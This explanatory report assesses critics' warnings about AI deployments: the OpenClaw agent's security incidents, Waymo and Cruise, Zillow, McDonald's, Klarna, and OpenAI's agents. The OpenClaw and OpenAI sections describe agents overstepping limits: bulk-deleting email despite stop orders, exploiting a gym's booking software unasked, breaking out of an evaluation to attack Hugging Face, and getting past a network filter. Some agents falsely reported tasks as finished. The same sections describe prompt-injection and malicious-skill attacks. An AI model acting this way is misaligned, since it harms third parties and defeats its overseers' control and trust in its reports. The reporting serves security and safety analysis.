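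A typical ClawHavoc skill offered something ordinary, such as summaries of YouTube videos. Its professional-looking instructions told the user to first install another program, which was malware. On a Mac, the malware could copy saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. Antivirus programs couldn't inspect the Windows version because the attackers had put it in a password-protected file.

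The campaign took very little effort to run. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The attackers also inflated the download counts and ratings of their skills to rank them above legitimate ones.

Other companies' counts of malicious skills varied. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by 5 February, including 677 to a single account. On 16 February, Koi's own count was only 824, out of more than 10,700 skills. Antiy may have used a broader definition or included skills that ClawHub had already removed. Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks. A separate Snyk audit, described in *SoK*, found that 283 of 3,984 skills (7.1%)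 exposed passwords or keys in plain text, which can happen through carelessness rather than malice.

A user who installed five skills at random from Koi's original 2,857 would have had about a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious one. Real users don't choose at random, since some would have stuck to well-known skills and others would have trusted ratings that the attackers had inflated. Because some download counts were fake, we can't use them to estimate the number of victims. These researchers showed that ClawHub had a serious problem, but not how many people lost money or passwords because of it.

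### A flaw in the program itself

Users who avoided ClawHub and kept their installation off the public internet were still vulnerable to a flaw that Oasis Security found in OpenClaw itself. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) explains that when a user visited a malicious web page, code on the page could connect to the copy of OpenClaw running on the same computer. OpenClaw didn't limit password guesses from its own machine, so the code could keep guessing until it got in. The code could then register itself as a trusted device, which OpenClaw approved without asking the user, and take control of the agent.

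OpenClaw's developers released a fix on 26 February, less than 24 hours after Oasis reported the flaw. They had also just fixed six flaws found by Endor Labs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. But OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, so each user has to install the update. By July users were complaining that OpenClaw sometimes failed to start after an update, which gave them a reason to delay updating.

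### What went wrong for real users

In late February Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer. As in the Replit case, an instruction alone didn't prevent the damage. Another user reported that the agent had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage, according to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026).

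A larger incident began on 28 January with an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used an agent to sort incoming problem reports. An attacker used the title of one report to tell the agent to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. According to Krebs on Security, the update installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

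The weakness was in Cline, so the incident doesn't count against OpenClaw's own security. But prompt injection affected thousands of computers outside a laboratory. An unwanted installation gives an attacker much of what they would need for a theft, though it isn't itself a theft.

In August 2026, an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class. According to TechSpot, the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to jump the queue, which he hadn't asked it to do. Nobody had attacked the agent, and its owner got what he wanted. The gym and its other members were worse off, and they had no say in how he set up his agent.

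### The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*

The best-known academic warning came from Shapira and colleagues in February. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could use email and the chat service Discord, and run any command on their own virtual machines.

Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or ran destructive commands. One disabled its own email program while trying to protect a secret, because it had no tool for deleting the message. Several reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help forge an email. The researchers were looking for failures, so we can't estimate from their eleven case studies how often an ordinary user would see one.

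Steinberger objected in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the researchers had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad powers and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. This is partly fair, because Shapira and colleagues did remove restrictions on the agents' tools and in some cases gave them administrator powers. But OpenClaw still left its sandbox off by default six months later, so in that respect the test matched ordinary use. The virtual machines also kept the agents away from anyone's personal files, which is more protection than a user gets by installing OpenClaw on a laptop.

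He also argued that OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, so strangers who share an agent also share its access. This addresses the cases where strangers gave the agent orders over Discord, but even an agent with only one owner has to read what strangers send if it manages that owner's inbox.

### Six thousand emails

Fernando Irarrázaval tested this risk in public by giving an OpenClaw agent named Fiu an email address and a file of secrets. The challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), offered $1,000 to the first person who got Fiu to reveal the secrets. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails in three days. They posed as administrators and auditors, and one claimed to be Fiu from the future. In June, Willison (2026) reported that about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and nobody had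 succeeded.

This is good evidence that a strong model can resist simple attacks. Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Irarrázaval thought that was probably why nobody succeeded. His prompt had only about 15 lines of security instructions.

The test was easier for the agent than real use. People sent an average of about three emails each, and most didn't build up a conversation over time, an approach Irarrázaval considered more dangerous. Fiu began skipping emails as probable attacks, and after about 500 it noted in its memory that this looked like a security exercise. Its instructions also barred it from ever running commands because of an email, a rule too strict for an owner who wants an agent to act on colleagues' requests.

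The result surprised Willison, who thought training had made these attacks much harder. He still advised against using an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

The emails used about $500 of computing, or roughly eight cents per attempt, and Google suspended Fiu's account because of the traffic. An attacker who can't steal anything from an agent can still run up its owner's bill or take it offline.

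### Who gained from a free program

OpenClaw has no sales, so warnings could not reduce them. But on 15 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company to work on personal agents. He said OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source, with OpenAI's support. Steinberger wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and acknowledged that this would take a lot more thought about safety.

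Companies that sell AI models also gain from OpenClaw, because every agent needs a model. With the default settings, an agent contacts its model 48 times a day even if its owner asks for nothing. Nvidia sells the chips that run many of these models. According to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat*, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said at the company's conference in March that every company needed an OpenClaw strategy. The blog, which is critical of OpenClaw, put the project's GitHub stars at more than 300,000. Security companies benefited too. Koi's report on malicious skills ends by promoting Koi's own tools for detecting them.

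In the earlier cost model, a developer who gives software away bears very little of the loss when it fails, so we would expect too little spending on repairs. More went into repairing OpenClaw than this because richer companies wanted to use it or sell things that work with it. Steinberger says that Nvidia contributed engineers, Tencent provided full-time maintainers, and OpenAI supplied computing power and a tool for finding security flaws.

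### The repairs

Outsiders sent the project 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 as real and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected a larger share of the reports labelled critical, 95 out of 109, and accepted the other 14.

Many of the invalid reports described things OpenClaw is supposed to do, such as running commands. Not calling these behaviors bugs is reasonable, but it means the count leaves out much of the risk critics had in mind. For example, an agent that obeys a malicious email may be using its permissions as the developers intended.

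The maintainers also improved the screening of skills on ClawHub. In one month they closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of which were appeals over skills that the automatic check had wrongly flagged. Trail of Bits, a security company, also reported getting past the check. ClawHub therefore still needs people to review skills, and the number of skills grew from 2,857 to more than 10,700 in about two weeks in February.

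OpenClaw moved to a nonprofit foundation in July. At the end of August it released version 2.0, which keeps passwords out of the chat history and the text the model sees, and shows where an add-on came from before the user installs it. Users can also restrict the agent to one folder, and they have to approve an automated task again if its behavior changes. But the sandbox was still off by default. In March James Wilson, a technology journalist, had said that far too many people were installing OpenClaw on their own devices without isolating it. Those people would benefit most from having the sandbox on by default, because they are unlikely to turn it on themselves.

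Trail of Bits also audited OpenClaw's code, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported the results on 21 September. The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: two high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The developers fixed all those they could act on. Some of the vulnerabilities let an agent that was already working on a task keep its access after the owner had revoked it. In others, OpenClaw checked permission for one thing and then did something slightly different.

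ClawBeat's article is an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account, so it isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI both supports OpenClaw and is a partner in the audit programme that Trail of Bits describes in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Even so, finding no critical flaws is an improvement on the 14 the maintainers had accepted by April. The problems ClawBeat describes are mistakes in how OpenClaw handles permissions, and fixing them doesn't stop a model from misusing the permissions it has.

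### The warnings in late 2026

The critics were right that OpenClaw was insecure and that dangerous installations and malicious skills were common in early 2026. Steinberger agrees that nothing with OpenClaw's abilities is "safe by default". We don't know how often these installations and skills led to losses, because the researchers didn't count victims.

Anyone who ran the ClawHavoc malware could have lost their cryptocurrency savings and most of their passwords, but the incidents that users described publicly were mostly milder, such as lost emails and unwanted messages. These reports probably aren't typical, because people are more likely to post about such problems than about a stolen wallet they haven't noticed yet.

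Seri's forecast about companies is hard to score. Steinberger wrote within months that companies were running OpenClaw in production, but he didn't say how many. In *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, Joseph Perry (2026) was still warning companies in November about the access OpenClaw gets.

The warnings about OpenClaw are best judged as correct, though the harm has been bearable. The developers fixed many specific flaws, but the agent still needs broad access to be useful, and its users bear most of the risk. Its popularity has declined since the spring, and in the top Hacker News comment on version 2.0, a user asked who was still using it. TechSpot attributes the decline to competition rather than security. ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Scout now do much of what OpenClaw does, inside products that people already pay for. Their makers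 have more to lose from a failure than a volunteer project does, so they have a stronger reason to limit what their agents can access.

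## Why did Waymo expand while Cruise closed?

Pedestrians can't refuse a driverless taxi on their street the way people can decline to install OpenClaw. In 2023 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under the same regulators. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. By March 2026 Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. These two cases are the closest this field has to a controlled experiment, though the two companies' cars didn't drive equally well.

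### Objections before the permits

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. The fire department had reported driverless cars that blocked its engines or drove into emergency scenes. This problem is separate from collisions, since a car that stops whenever it can't interpret a situation may delay an ambulance without ever injuring anyone directly.

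Little crash data was available at the time. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) later compared crash rates over the companies' early driverless miles in the city, about one million for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million miles, fewer than human ride-hail drivers. Cruise had about 59 under one of its permits and 64 under the other, more than the human drivers. At these rates, Waymo had only about 14 crashes and Cruise about 45, but chance is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in rates. Where and when each company drove could explain some of it.

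### The collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned into its worst accident, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A woman was crossing a street at night against the pedestrian signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car.

The Cruise car started braking a quarter of a second before it reached the woman and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. A human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

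The serious technical failure came after the impact. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second while its software decided what to do next. Its lidar sensors, which locate objects with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from recognising this. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, and stopped only because it detected that its wheels were turning at different speeds and treated this as a malfunction.

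Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Cruise had designed the car to pull over so that it wouldn't block traffic, which was close to what the city had complained about, but pulling over made this accident worse.

In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It said it had developed an update that would have kept the car still.

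### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met officials later that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself".

When Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the company's driverless permits, a poor internet connection may have made the video freeze or go blank at the important moments. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the same video without interruption, noticed the car had moved again, and asked to see it several more times. One Cruise employee, who was also watching for the first time, described the moment as a "jolt of lightning".

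Cruise also left out the dragging when it briefed the CPUC by phone. A Cruise employee remembered offering to show the video, but the CPUC's analyst did not. Cruise sent the video to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, within hours of meeting with the agency. Reporters saw a version that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

When the DMV asked for a fuller video, Cruise showed officials one on 13 October that left out footage from the low front cameras, which gave the clearest view of the impact and the dragging. The officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise had failed to disclose the car's second movement. In December the CPUC ordered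 Cruise to show why it shouldn't face penalties for withholding information for 15 days.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Early news reports had wrongly said that the Cruise car hit the woman first, and executives were so intent on correcting this that they neglected the part of the accident that was Cruise's fault.

The law firm found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview the officials who said Cruise had misled them. It also recorded a second-hand account of a Cruise employee expressing relief that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. The evidence that Cruise failed to disclose the dragging is strong, but its employees' intentions are harder to establish.

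### Would full disclosure have saved Cruise?

The DMV's first reason for suspending the permits was the car's behaviour, so it might have suspended them even if Cruise had described the dragging at once. But the fault was specific, and Cruise had proposed a fix that regulators could have tested. Once they doubted what Cruise told them, they also had reason to doubt its assurances about the repair.

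Cruise soon paused its driverless cars everywhere. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his co-founder Daniel Kan resigned in November, and a month later the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). IoT World Today reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise. In the earlier cost model, regulators raised Cruise's share of the loss above 100% by suspending it, because the suspension cost the company far more than it was likely to owe one injured person.

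GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the accident. When it stopped, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the taxi business. The failure to disclose therefore explains the suspension better than the closure. It probably contributed to both, since Cruise lost a year while Waymo kept adding riders. But GM had other uses for its money and might have given up on an expensive taxi service anyway.

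### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
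| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag opened | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. They also count each vehicle in a crash separately. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the first rate would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

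Police never hear about many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report even slight contact to NHTSA. For crashes with any injury, Waymo therefore raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo would still have about 74% fewer.

Waymo said in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That claim is too confident, because without the correction the number of crashes avoided falls to about 510.

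Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals by assuming that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If we treat the human rate as exact, this method gives a reduction of 79% to 85% for injury crashes. The range for serious crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only three such crashes. These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

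The results for individual cities depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco but only 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Part of that gap could reflect how the police record injuries rather than how people drive.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, which Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, applied the same methods to 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo did the research itself, but anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations.

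Insurance claims provide a partial check on Waymo's safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from newer cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re led an earlier version of this research with Waymo.

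Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect human drivers to cause only a few deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. With numbers this small, one bad crash could change the result. A later section covers how many miles a reliable comparison would need.

### Problems that don't count as crashes

These statistics don't include blocked fire engines. In March 2026 San Francisco was still concerned about stalled Waymo cars that police or firefighters sometimes had to move. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. Excluding these crashes makes the comparison fairer, but it omits some of the harm that a badly placed car can cause.

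Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled its software over this in December 2025, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board were both investigating by March 2026. Because passing a school bus doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits someone, a company's cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still make a dangerous mistake that a careful person wouldn't.

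The results also apply only to certain conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and none of the five areas in the data gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is appropriate for measuring the effect of replacing the average driver with Waymo, but not for comparing Waymo with a sober, attentive driver.

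### Rides and empty miles

Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, and about 500,000 a week by March 2026, a 50-fold increase. In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, a record for the state. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported a further expansion at the end of October. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would still complete only about 0.2% as many trips in a year as Uber did in 2025, when Uber completed about 13.5 billion.

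Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carry no passenger. This raises the cost of each ride and may make the safety figures look slightly better, because an empty car has no one to injure. It can't explain most of the safety result, since airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by 82% too.

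Driving without passengers also adds traffic. If Waymo drives two miles for every mile that a passenger would otherwise have driven, its injury crashes per mile replaced double to about 1.34 per million, still 64% below the human rate. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, both of those miles are added car traffic.

### Tesla's supervised approach

Tesla has sold millions of cars with software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner supervises. Waymo and Cruise had to persuade regulators before carrying passengers without a driver, but Tesla could sell its software widely because a person remained responsible for the car.

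That arrangement doesn't always protect the company. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot software and had looked away to find his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and Tesla said it would appeal. The driver's inattention resembles that of people who approve a coding agent's commands all day and stop reading them.

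Tesla has also started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, but in March 2026 it still lacked the permits to run driverless taxis in California. The miles its cars drive under their owners' supervision can't be compared directly with Waymo's, because the owners prevent some of the crashes the software would otherwise have had.

### What the comparison supports

Waymo's record refutes the fear that driverless taxis would injure more people than human drivers do, at least on the city streets where it operates. San Francisco's complaint about blocked emergency vehicles was right, but the problem didn't stop Waymo from growing while firefighters were still moving its cars. Cruise belongs under "right and decisive" if we take the warning to be that its cars weren't ready to drive alone. But Cruise lost its permits over a fault that the fire department's reports hadn't described.

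Waymo and Cruise had different records, so it is also unwise to judge a whole type of product at once. Anyone who trusted both companies in 2023, or rejected both, would have been wrong about one of them. The early crash rates could have helped distinguish them, but Chen and Shladover published their comparison five months after the accident.

Cruise's case is good evidence that hiding a fault, or just failing to mention it, can turn a repairable problem into the loss of a permit. But we can't tell from it how much disclosure matters compared with safe driving or a patient owner, because Waymo also had the better crash record and Alphabet kept funding it. To separate these causes, we would need a company with Cruise's crash rate that told its regulators everything on the first day.

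## Which AI deployments were withdrawn, paused or rebuilt, and had the critics named the cause?

Most companies that withdraw an AI product decide to do so themselves, though regulators suspended Cruise's permits. Zillow closed a business that bought houses with the help of an algorithm, McDonald's switched off a system that took spoken orders, and the payments company Klarna went back to hiring customer-service staff. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and shelved a model after its agents attacked another company. Critics had usually noticed a real weakness in these products, but not always the one that caused the most damage.

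### Zillow's home-buying algorithm

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business made owners quick cash offers, did light repairs and resold the houses. Zillow told investors that its experience valuing homes by algorithm gave it an advantage over rivals such as Opendoor.

The clearest early warning came from an economics paper, *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020), which studied companies of this kind in five American housing markets. The companies bought houses for about 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar ones, and earned about 5% on resale, before costs. But to make an offer within hours, they had to rely on facts that an algorithm can process, such as a house's size and age. An algorithm has trouble with things the owner knows about, such as the view or a neglected house next door.

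This leads to adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer are mostly those for whom it is too generous. Suppose an algorithm values 100 houses at $300,000 each, which is right on average, but half are worth $315,000 and half $285,000. The company offers $289,200, which is 3.6% below its valuation. Owners of the better houses would lose $25,800 by accepting, so most of them refuse. Owners of the worse houses gain $4,200, and the company loses that much on each one before paying for any repairs. Akerlof's used-car market has the same problem, except that its buyers know they can't tell good cars from bad.

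Buchak and colleagues found that the companies avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to value, and earned the least on difficult houses when they did buy them. In the researchers' simulation, the companies' market share would have quadrupled if they had known everything the sellers knew. Even with perfect technology, they would have made no more than 20% of sales, because an empty house costs money until it sells, and the company may not notice a leaking roof until the damage is serious. The researchers concluded that the business was profitable only for houses that were easy to value and quick to sell. A company that made money this way on a small scale could therefore lose money by expanding.

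Zillow expanded its home-buying business anyway. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the company at first hired local estate agents to price each house, compared their prices with the algorithm's, and had a second team check the offers. It later cut back both human checks to send offers faster. The business helped Zillow make a record profit of $52 million in the first quarter of 2021, according to Fortune (2022), and Zillow then bought houses even faster.

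House prices rose so quickly that spring that Zillow's forecasts were too low, and many owners turned down its offers. This account of the company's response comes mostly from a lawsuit by its investors, whose allegations are summarised in court orders in an appendix that Zillow (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court. According to the investors, Zillow had a target of 5,000 houses a month and was falling behind its competitors, so it started a programme called Project Ketchup. Managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand.

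A 7% increase is more than the margin that Buchak and colleagues had measured. If a company would normally buy a house for $300,000 and sell it for $315,000, paying 7% more raises the purchase price to $321,000 and turns a $15,000 gain into a $6,000 loss. Some increase was reasonable while the forecasts were too low, but Redfin, a competitor, had started making more cautious offers in March.

Employees noticed that too many owners were accepting Zillow's offers. Inman (2021) quotes one who said the company was buying 74% of the houses whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said. A company that pays too much should expect more owners to accept, but the increase also looks like success to a company that is trying to grow.

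The investors also allege that Project Ketchup cut the rates Zillow paid for renovations, so contractors turned down work and unsold houses piled up. Bloomberg found that the median time Zillow held a house before selling it rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. By then, two-thirds of the Zillow listings that one group of analysts examined were priced below what Zillow had paid.

On 2 November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million. The houses then sold for more than Zillow had expected. Zillow (2022) reported final write-downs of $405 million, but the segment that included home buying still lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

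Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the end of its home-buying business on the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The company also said the business could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would take too much capital, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Insiders told Bloomberg that the problem was how Zillow had used its software, not the data or the code.

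These explanations overlap, but they aren't the same as the economists' warning. A bad market forecast affects every house a company buys, while adverse selection affects which houses it ends up with. Neither explains why managers would raise the algorithm's prices. Stanford GSB reported that Amit Seru, one of the four economists, wasn't surprised by the closure, and Columbia Business School published a co-author's claim that the work had anticipated it. That claim is mostly fair, because they had identified the thin margin and the danger of expanding beyond easy houses, but they hadn't predicted that Zillow would deliberately pay more than its own model recommended.

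The Columbia article adds that a valuation error of just over 5% can be enough to attract problem houses. In 2021 the median error of the estimates on Zillow's website was 2% for houses already on the market and 6.9% for the rest. The higher figure is more relevant, since many people who sell to such a company never list their house. But Zillow didn't simply offer the website's estimate, so these errors don't show how far off its offers were.

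Zillow's losses fell mostly on its own shareholders and about 2,000 employees, while the homeowners it overpaid came out ahead. Its share price fell 32% in two days. In October 2026, three weeks after the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to investors who said it had misled them (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). A French edition of the story, *Zillow va verser 212,5 millions de dollars pour régler un recours collectif*, adds that insurance would cover about $48 million, Zillow admitted no wrongdoing, and a judge still had to approve the deal. Zillow's lawyers had argued that it disclosed the risks of a venture that "simply did not work out" (KSL, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*).

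The economists' warning counts as "right and decisive", although the volume target probably made the losses much larger than the weakness they described would have caused alone.

### McDonald's and spoken orders

McDonald's began testing automated order-taking at its drive-throughs in 2021, the year it sold its voice-technology unit to IBM. More than 100 restaurants used the system. In June 2024 the company told franchisees that it was ending the partnership and would switch the system off by 26 July, according to The Washington Times (2024).

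Customers had complained for years that McDonald's AI drive-thru system misheard them, and many posted videos of the results. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* reports "scores of complaints", but these are weak evidence of how often orders went wrong, because people film absurd orders and rarely film correct ones.

Accuracy figures from the companies aren't much more informative. Popeyes reported 97% accuracy in a British trial of a similar system. If that means 97% of orders were right, a restaurant with 1,000 orders a day would get 30 wrong. If it means 97% of items were right, and a typical order has four items, about 89% of orders would be entirely correct (0.97⁴) and about 115 would be wrong. Human staff mishear people too, so either figure needs to be compared with their error rate.

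McDonald's never publicly blamed errors for its decision. According to Restaurant Business, its memo to franchisees mentioned "successes to date" and said the company wanted to explore voice ordering more broadly and would decide on a future system by the end of the year. The headline of Morris (2024), *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*, makes the change sound more permanent than the memo does. About a month later, Taco Bell embraced the same kind of technology, and Fortune (2024) reported that McDonald's still expected to use AI at its drive-throughs.

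If McDonald's ended the trial because of mistakes, the customers' complaints were right and were reason enough to drop IBM's system, though not to give up on voice ordering in general. McDonald's published no figure for the trial's cost, but the harm to customers was small because they could usually have a wrong order corrected at the window. The company also limited the damage by testing in a small number of restaurants and keeping staff who could take over.

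### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made much bolder claims. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in 2023 that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", according to Gizmodo. The company stopped hiring, and in 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. By December its workforce had fallen by 22% to 3,500, mostly because it didn't replace people who left, according to Fortune (2024).

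Some reports overstated the job cuts. Gizmodo wrote that Klarna's headcount had dropped from 3,800 to 2,000 by 2024. Finextra describes 2,000 as Klarna's ambition, which fits better with the 3,500 employees the company had at the end of that year.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said the approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again, according to Fortune (2025). He now thought it critical that customers could always reach a human. Klarna said it was "evolving" its strategy.

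The figures Klarna had publicised couldn't have revealed this problem, because they measured how much work the assistant did but not how well it did it. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the total, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. If that was the work of 700 people, each would have handled about 3,300 a month, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day. Most of these conversations must have been simple. An assistant can do well on thousands of easy questions and still fail the smaller number of customers with a disputed payment, who are most likely to need help.

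Klarna kept the assistant. Sacra reports that by early 2026 the company estimated the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents, with people on flexible terms handling the cases that needed them. The figure is Klarna's own and Sacra is a weak source, but it suggests that the automated share of the work grew after the supposed retreat.

People who doubted that a chatbot could replace most of a customer-service department were right about quality, but Klarna's rehiring didn't prove that the assistant had failed. Klarna belongs under "right and repaired", though it hasn't published how the lower quality affected its customers, or evidence that the repair worked.

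### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

The most serious case involved agents that OpenAI was still testing. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report.

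METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated separately. It reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying more to find out how the test scored them than to steal the answers.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

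Less than three weeks later, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Asking a chatbot for help is much less harmful than breaking into a company, but in both cases an agent escaped an environment meant to contain it, so whatever OpenAI repaired in August hadn't solved that problem.

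At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The reports didn't include a failure rate, which would help outsiders judge how serious this was.

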